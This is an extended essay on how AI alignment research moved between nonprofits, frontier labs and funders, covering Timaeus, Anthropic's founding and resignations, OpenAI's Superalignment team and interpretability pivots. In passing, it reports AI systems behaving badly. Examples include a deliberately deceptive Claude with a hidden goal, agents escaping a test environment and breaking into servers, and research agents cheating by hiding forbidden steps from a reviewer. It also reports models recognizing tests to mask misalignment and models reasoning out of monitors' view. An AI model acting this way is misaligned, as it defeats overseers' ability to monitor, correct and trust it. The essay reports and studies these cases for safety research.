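Timaeus started in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, so its founders knew about the model when they chose to work on theory. They thought that developers shape a model mainly through its training data, without knowing how the data affects the model's internal workings. They hoped to find out using singular learning theory, a body of mathematics developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe.

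The theory measures how much a network's parameters can change without making it worse. Suppose a network has a single parameter w, whose best value is zero. If its error is w², then w has to stay within 0.01 of zero to keep the error below 0.0001. If the error is w⁴, w only has to stay within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. In Watanabe's theory the second solution counts as simpler, and a learner with limited data tends to favour it. Timaeus estimates a version of this quantity, the local learning coefficient, while a network trains.

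Unlike Kosoy's group, Timaeus has results on language models. In a small two-layer model, changes in the coefficient divided training into stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later formed the induction heads that Redwood had studied. Researchers could use the coefficient to detect a change in the network's structure that was hard to see in its prediction error, which fell smoothly.

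So far this is mostly a better way to describe what a network has learned, and Timaeus still needs to show that it can predict or prevent a dangerous change. The theory also has a gap, because Watanabe proved his results for an idealized learner that weighs all possible parameter settings, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. The stages in small models suggest the theory is still informative in practice, but they don't show how far it can be trusted for a model the size of GPT-4.

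## The movement of alignment research into frontier labs

Timaeus and ARC develop their ideas on small networks and hope the results will carry over to much larger ones. Anthropic's founders thought that safety researchers had to study the largest models directly, and that this required a company that could build them and still put safety first.

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021. All of them had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive, thought OpenAI had become too commercial.

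When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they kept their research method and their forecast that larger models would keep getting better, but changed who would control the research. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes how several of them worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, which was partly a result of that forecast. The leaders of MIRI and Redwood, by contrast, abandoned programmes that had disappointed them.

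### Why safety research might need the largest models

Anthropic published *Core views* in March 2023, six days before GPT-4 came out. It gave four reasons for working on frontier models:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue for rival answers and a person judges.
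- Researchers need to know how a method's effects change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic also wanted to get new safety methods into products quickly. It acknowledged that its research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

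Model size matters. For example, nobody could have measured the full GPT-3's skill at addition by studying only the smaller versions.

Working at a frontier lab can give researchers access to models that outsiders cannot retrain. In 2023, Vox observed Evan Hubinger of Anthropic trying to build a deceptive version of Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to find out whether ordinary training on human feedback would remove the hidden goal. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned him that it might, since crude deception could disappear simply because it is inefficient. Hubinger needed a capable model that he could retrain, and outsiders could not retrain Claude in this way in 2023. They can try something similar on an open model, as Palisade did when it undid the safety training of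 Llama 2-Chat.

Other research has needed only much smaller models. Redwood tested explanations on a two-layer model, and ARC estimated rare events in models with one to four layers. In a 2023 index of research agendas, Gavin Leech and a colleague listed about twelve full-time staff and some fifty part-time volunteers doing interpretability at the open-model collective EleutherAI. They estimated that perhaps 80 people, spread over Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Apollo and smaller groups, were trying to reconstruct in full what networks compute. The big labs seemed to be relying most on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI. That fits Anthropic's point about methods that need large models.

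This point is weaker now that anyone can download models more capable than the Claude of early 2023. Outsiders can also study the effects of size by comparing open models, though not up to the largest sizes. The case for frontier models remains strong for studying what the newest systems can do or might hide, but METR and Apollo have answered some of those questions without building a model. Anthropic's four reasons therefore show that some safety researchers need good access to frontier models, and a job at a lab is only one way to get it. In 2023 it was often the only practical way, since ARC Evals could not retrain GPT-4 or test the final version before its release.

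Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes notes on his reading, found *Core views* unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. In his note *Anthropic*, he thought the founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that any claim that they would resist needed a long defence. He also found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

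### How many researchers work where

Nobody has a reliable count of alignment researchers by employer. Journalists reported an estimate that about 50 people worldwide worked full-time on technical safety in 2020, but it was not broken down by employer. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven people at the end of that year, which is one of the few firm figures for a lab.

The most detailed lists are the work of a forum user who counted full-time technical safety researchers, organization by organization, in 2022 and again in 2025. Sorting the organizations by type gives these approximate figures:

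| Employer | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 55 | 90 |
| Universities | 70 | 135 |
| Governments | 0 | 50 |
| Nonprofits, smaller companies and independent researchers | 150 | 340 |
| Total | 275 | 615 |

By these figures, the labs' share fell from about 20% to 15%, but the lab figures are the least certain. In 2022 the compiler used staff pages, correspondence with employees, LinkedIn and the names on publications. He put Anthropic at 15 but thought the true number could be from 5 to 40. For 2025 he found organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. The 2025 list includes one nonprofit twice, which the table corrects. It also gives CHAI, the Berkeley centre, 10 researchers, but a member of the centre estimated 18. The same person pointed out that the method misses people who work on safety at organizations that don't describe themselves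 as safety organizations.

A third count of safety staff at the labs produced very different results. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked the labs how many they had, and they declined to answer. She then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of them, three times its figure on the 2025 list.

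Glass.ai used a broader definition than the forum lists. It included people who work on security or on chatbots' effects on users' mental health, as well as outsiders who had reported software flaws for a reward. The three largest labs still called Glass.ai's numbers too low, though none provided its own. Anthropic objected that safety was part of all its key teams' work. If 373 replaces the 90 in the table, the labs' share rises to about two fifths, but that compares a broad count inside the labs with a narrower one outside.

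Leech also guessed that about 1,000 people, far more than 373, worked on training models to behave as users want, with methods such as human feedback. He described the money behind this work as a large fraction of the AI industry. If all of it counts as alignment research, most of the field was inside companies by 2023, but if only research aimed at much more capable systems counts, most of it was outside.

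Under any definition of alignment research, the labs went from a few small teams in 2020 to at least about a hundred people, and probably several hundred. Nonprofits, universities and governments were also hiring throughout, so the labs did not grow mainly by taking researchers from them.

### People who moved, and what their organizations decided

Several well-known researchers did move, but in each of the cases below the organization they left carried on with its own plans.

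| Person | Move | The organization they left |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI to Anthropic, by mid-2023 | MIRI turned to communication and policy, and kept its agent foundations team for another year |
| Ethan Perez | FAR.AI, which he co-founded, to Anthropic | FAR.AI grew into an institute with its own agenda |
| Paul Christiano | ARC to the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | ARC continued its theoretical research under Jacob Hilton |
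| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, November 2025 | Open Philanthropy remained a funder |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic to METR, 2026 | Anthropic kept its safety team |

Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, left to experiment on language models, which MIRI itself never did on any large scale. Christiano's case is even clearer because he had founded ARC.

Some people changed employers without changing their work. Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, and later joined Anthropic. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he described the move to Carnegie as a way to continue the work he had been doing for more than a year. Others moved between labs. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic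 in August 2024 and moved to a new company, Thinking Machines, six months later. OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024.

Governments offered another route to frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had about 50 technical safety staff on the 2025 list, more than any lab. Staff at a government institute do not depend on AI companies for their salaries, but they still need the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models.

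### One researcher's reasons for joining a lab

Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon AI would transform the world and how dangerous it would be. His role at Anthropic was to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When he announced the move, he discussed the objections to it at unusual length.

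One concern about the job was that most of the risk of extinction from misaligned AI may come from systems that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. Carlsmith gave this some weight, but he thought that obedient systems could also cause a catastrophe, and that the document would affect other dangers, such as power-seeking people misusing AI.

He also considered whether Anthropic makes the world worse by intensifying the race. He thought it probably did more good than harm, because a lab can do things outsiders can't, such as showing other companies how to test for danger and sharing the evidence it finds. He was less sure of this than he would have liked. But he did not think the answer settled whether he should work there, since one person's safety work can do good even at a harmful company.

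He had only partial answers on some points. He accepted that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who worry about AI, which may encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticize the company. He knew that his colleagues, salary and any equity could change his views, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. Under the publishing terms he had negotiated, Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write about anything else in his own name.

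### Commercial pressure and help to capabilities

Critics of safety work inside labs often point to training on human feedback. It began partly as alignment research and then contributed to ChatGPT, whose success gave every lab a reason to move faster. In 2023 Anthropic maintained that this had been genuine safety research. Later methods such as Constitutional AI built on it, and developers may invest more in safety if safer models are also more useful. Both sides can be right, because the method made models easier to direct and also much easier to sell.

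Critics say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later pushed it without admitting to a change of policy. *Core views* did not rule out pushing the frontier. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, but it had already begun to release Claude.

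Commercial pressure has driven some staff away. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was exploring advertising in ChatGPT, where people discuss their illnesses and private worries. She feared OpenAI would design the product to keep people using it. In the same week Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that it was hard to let values truly govern actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit. He thought the AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that people had to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz agreed about culture in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and added that people determined to get around rules will find a way.

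In an earlier forum exchange, a critic argued that safety staff who can't keep up with the pace of development have a nearly ceremonial role. Someone gave the reply that supporters of working at labs have long given, that even ceremonial staff are useful because they learn what is going on, may influence colleagues over lunch, and can leave a record of their concerns or become whistleblowers. The critic asked when any of them would actually speak up, and many did in autumn 2026.

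### The resignations of September 2026

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had left Anthropic and the AI industry. His job had been training new models, not safety research. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

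Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger, by then one of its alignment science leads, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He considered the risk from existing models low but was worried about superintelligence. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not on track to find one.

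This is hard to reconcile with *Core views*. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Its role would then be to gather evidence and warn the world so that such systems could be stopped from being built. Anthropic said it should always assume it might be in this scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary. Hubinger's remark suggests that it did not yet have that evidence.

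Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition makes every lab spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. Many of his former colleagues were terrified of what they were building, but felt that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Benton thought even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, but that there was neither the political will to do it nor legal protection for companies that agreed to restrain themselves together. He doubted the political will would appear while only the companies could see what their newest systems were doing, so he chose to work on outside assessment.

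### Bengio's call to leave

A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. He had made a similar mistake himself, playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he did not want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out.

Bengio conceded that people inside the labs had far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejected the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be less careful. He thought no company or country was ready to build such systems safely.

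Bengio offered an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, but he wrote that it lacked time and people. He was therefore recruiting for his own organization as well as giving moral advice. His offer answers researchers who think only a company can afford serious technical work, though it will take years to show whether LawZero can build useful systems by a different method.

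Karnofsky has defended the opposite view while working at Anthropic. He thinks too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, so he disputes that everyone would like to slow down and is going fast only to beat the others. He thinks these companies would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they could then hire the people who want to work at the frontier. In his view, a careful lab can do more good by developing cheap safety measures that its rivals might copy. This is a reasonable argument against one company stopping alone, but a weaker one against Bengio's request, because safety staff could leave a lab without the lab closing.

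In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours suggests how staff can put pressure on a lab from inside or outside it. He argues that labs are afraid of their employees deciding that they work for the bad guys, because the labs would then struggle to keep and hire the people they need. If he is right, safety staff have some influence as long as they are willing to object openly, and part of that influence comes from a credible threat to resign. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees.

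### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Soon afterwards, in early October, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it.

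Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said he heard that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). On 8 October the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

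OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also claimed to have found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had mentioned in their letter, but did not describe it. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them in the company, as ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports.

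Outsiders can't settle who is right. Most people who discussed the case publicly believed the researchers, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but they had seen little of the evidence. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's agreement in November to host six evaluators from Apollo is some evidence that it has not given up on outside scrutiny in general. Whatever its reason, OpenAI could dismiss the three without saying publicly exactly what they had done. Researchers at a nonprofit may also have to keep a lab's secrets, as METR's do, but the lab can't dismiss them.

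### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It made this commitment later in 2023, in its responsible scaling policy. This was an important reassurance for researchers who worried about joining a frontier lab, because their findings could in principle stop the company from developing more capable models.

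In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risks are acceptably low. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed this change among reasons to doubt the company, along with its large spending on using AI to speed up AI research and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden many state laws.

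Amodei answered Calvin at length in October with a list of his own: Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, delayed the release of its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and filtered requests about biology very strictly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these decisions had cost the company a good deal. They are evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but they do not replace the old commitment, because the company is free to decide differently next time.

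On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's one-sentence statement about extinction three years earlier. The center now accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so the signatures show wide distrust of Anthropic but little agreement about what its safety researchers should do instead.

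## Changes of course inside the labs' safety teams

A safety team inside a frontier lab can change its plans, as a nonprofit can, but the lab can also close the team. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic stayed open but stopped treating a complete explanation of neural networks as their main goal, and both published their reasons.

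### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team, led by Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive that decade. It expected its existing alignment methods, which depended on people judging what a model did, to fail for systems much smarter than people.

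The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the rest. People would have to trust this automated researcher before they could rely on its results, so the plan included several safeguards:

- other AI systems would help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone;
- automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model;
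- the team would deliberately train misaligned models to find out whether its tests caught them.

OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if it could convince other machine-learning and safety researchers with evidence. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise success.

Training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of the three pillars of Leike's earlier team at OpenAI, and most of that team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The announcement added a deadline and a large commitment of resources.

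In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", for use over four years. The amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added more computing power. If the total doubled every year, that share would fall to 2.5% after three years.

### The closure and OpenAI's account of it

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

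OpenAI told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company meet its safety goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI who had quit its governance research the month before, gave this some support when he said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee, whose job was to make recommendations on important decisions, not to do alignment research.

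More people left over the summer. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. He could not speak for all of them, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AI risk it published.

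The figures are one former employee's estimate. They cover AGI safety across the company, not just the Superalignment team, and may leave out people OpenAI hired in the meantime. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. In that statement, OpenAI did not give its own count or explain the departures.

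Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, found several safety teams at OpenAI in 2025, including ones for alignment, interpretability and robustness, and plans for another on misalignment. It found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda, although the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak had published his personal views. OpenAI had therefore kept doing alignment research, but without Superalignment's deadline and promised resources, which outsiders could have used to judge it.

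Leike complained about the company's priorities, and OpenAI described the closure as a reorganization. Neither attributed the closure to a failure of the research plan, so it is poor evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher is possible.

### Automated alignment research in 2026

Some of the people who wrote the plan took the idea elsewhere. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner left OpenAI in 2024 and went to Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) directly tested whether AI agents can do useful alignment research. The agents' task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

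For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. After an automated check of the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see and build on it.

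The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one test and none on another, its mean was zero, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

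For all ten behaviours, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for the same tests. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

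The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged. The humans could not test their ideas and revise them. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and since the scores were noisy, some of its lead was probably luck. The experiment shows that agents can easily try many methods and find good ones, but not that they have better ideas than people.

The researchers also detected agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the test, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. A 2.4% rate is manageable when a separate test shows whether a method worked, but it would be more worrying if people had to rely on the agents' own reports of their results.

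Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrasted these problems with two others: getting a model to report what it knows, which ARC illustrated with the hidden diamond, and supervising work that people cannot judge. OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team for problems like those two.

An automated researcher would also have to choose which projects to pursue. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near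 chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study not limited to safety research, found a related weakness. AI agents read the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals, more than 90,000 in all. The researchers compared these with papers people published in the same area in 2026. The agents often chose the same problems as people but were much less likely to find the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked the proposals down most for their chance of success.

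The agents have therefore done well when they could check their answers with a test, and poorly when they had to judge a plan without trying it. The four-year plan needed automated researchers for problems where people may have no reliable test, and nobody has shown that agents can do that work.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Concepts usually seemed to be spread over several neurons, though researchers had once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. In a three-neuron toy example from *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the first and second neurons firing together mean "cat", the first and third mean "chair", and the second and third mean "bread". A sparse autoencoder is another network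 that learns to find such combinations, called features. It translates each activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the original activation from the few that remain. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a limited number of features. The accuracy improved, but the team could not say how much accuracy was enough, or what an autoencoder with a given error was useful for.

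Detectors built from a few understandable features mostly did not handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than ordinary ones, as the team had predicted they would. The features were also disappointing for removing knowledge from a model. In a 2025 report, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, the team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the technique used to find the features.

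Sparse autoencoders were still useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it knew facts about a particular person or place. But simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Redwood had reached a similar view of simple methods two years earlier.

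In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team would now choose problems that mattered for AGI to arrive safely and measure its progress on tasks possible with existing models.

Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's tests, but partly because it had become much better at recognizing that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this crude method, which needed only one pair of prompts.

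Nanda and colleagues gave two main reasons for the change. They were disappointed with what ambitious interpretability had achieved, and new models showed behaviour worth studying, such as scheming and awareness of tests. The old techniques worked poorly on these models' long chains of reasoning. The expected arrival date of AGI mattered less to the decision. The team particularly valued work that would pay off if AGI came within two to five years, but would have wanted quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away. It also admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its work on sparse autoencoders, and did not rule out that reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment.

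One reader objected that this way of choosing projects would discourage the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, or promised results within ten years. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team does allow research driven by curiosity, but tries to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that confirms the finding. This guards against wasted years, though a deep theory could easily need more than two weeks before it passes such a test.

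Results on practical tasks can also be misleading. The team pointed out that a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions of lying could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives carefully.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic had been especially hopeful about interpretability. Amodei wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

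Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team's main long-term project had been to break a network down into understandable components and describe how they work together. The team now focused on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalize.

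Lindsey gave several reasons. Safety staff mostly monitor models by reading their answers and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

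The team also conceded that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text was going better. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had described one way to do this translation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair scored higher when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original, so the description had to contain information about the original.

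When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had to check such findings with other methods because the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

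The change fits a wider one at Anthropic. That same week, the company announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company's immediate needs may have influenced the interpretability team's choices, though the team had begun to shift months earlier.

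Others became more hopeful about the older goal. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from a preliminary audit of an open model that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. If so, researchers may have been wrong to think that networks scatter their concepts almost arbitrarily. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz considered the work important but some of the excitement overdone. Even knowing what most neurons respond to, researchers would still have much to learn about how neurons combine to produce a decision.

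### Who explained each change

| Team | Earlier plan | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment | Build an automated alignment researcher by 2027 | Team dissolved, some staff moved to other teams | OpenAI: closer integration with other research. Leike: products had taken priority over safety |
| Google DeepMind interpretability | Reverse-engineer networks completely | Practical problems, with tests of usefulness | The team: disappointing results, better models to study, mistakes of its own |
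| Anthropic interpretability | Explain networks fully in terms of their components | Safety work useful within 18 months, plus some basic research | The team: harder monitoring, more incidents to investigate, difficulty of a full explanation |

DeepMind's team gave the most complete explanation of its change of course. It named its old goal, described predictions that had failed and linked its new methods to those failures. Anthropic's team also named its old goal and gave evidence for the change, but emphasized new needs more than disappointment with its earlier research.

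OpenAI explained what would happen to the Superalignment researchers, but not what it had learned in ten months that made a separate team less useful. Most of the detailed criticism came from Leike and Kokotajlo, who left unhappy with the company. The interpretability researchers could explain their changes more easily because they were describing their own decisions about methods and did not have to accuse their employer of anything.

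Outsiders with access to an open model can repeat DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, but they have no similar way to check whether OpenAI did more alignment research or less after it spread the Superalignment staff across other teams.

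## Funding, staff and access as competing explanations

An organization can change direction because its money, staff or access to models changed, even if nobody there changed their mind. Outsiders can test such explanations more easily than claims about belief, because grants, departures and model releases have dates. If money caused a pivot, the pivot should come after the funding changed and move toward work that funders were paying for.

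### What the funders paid for

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the field's largest private funder for most of its history. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. A few large grants distort these totals. The 2017 total includes $30 million for OpenAI, and the 2021 total includes $11 million for CHAI to spend over five years.

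Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety work other than evaluations then fell. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counts $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of the 2024 total. The actual drop was probably smaller. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put the foundation's technical safety commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million, about half of it for benchmarks. That leaves about $25 million for everything else, a drop of about 60%.

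Governance grants, by contrast, rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $18.4 million in 2023, according to the *Genealogy* dataset. However, Open Philanthropy had already given $55 million in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University.

Many groups moved into evaluations and policy around 2023 and 2024, as they would have if they were following this money. But ARC Evals began in 2022 and Apollo in May 2023, before most of the benchmark funding, so in evaluations the funders seem to have followed researchers at least as much as they led them. Funding also does not easily explain why experimental alignment research grew in the same years that other technical grants fell.

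The largest sums came later. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these estimates for AI safety in a broad sense, which includes policy and training programmes:

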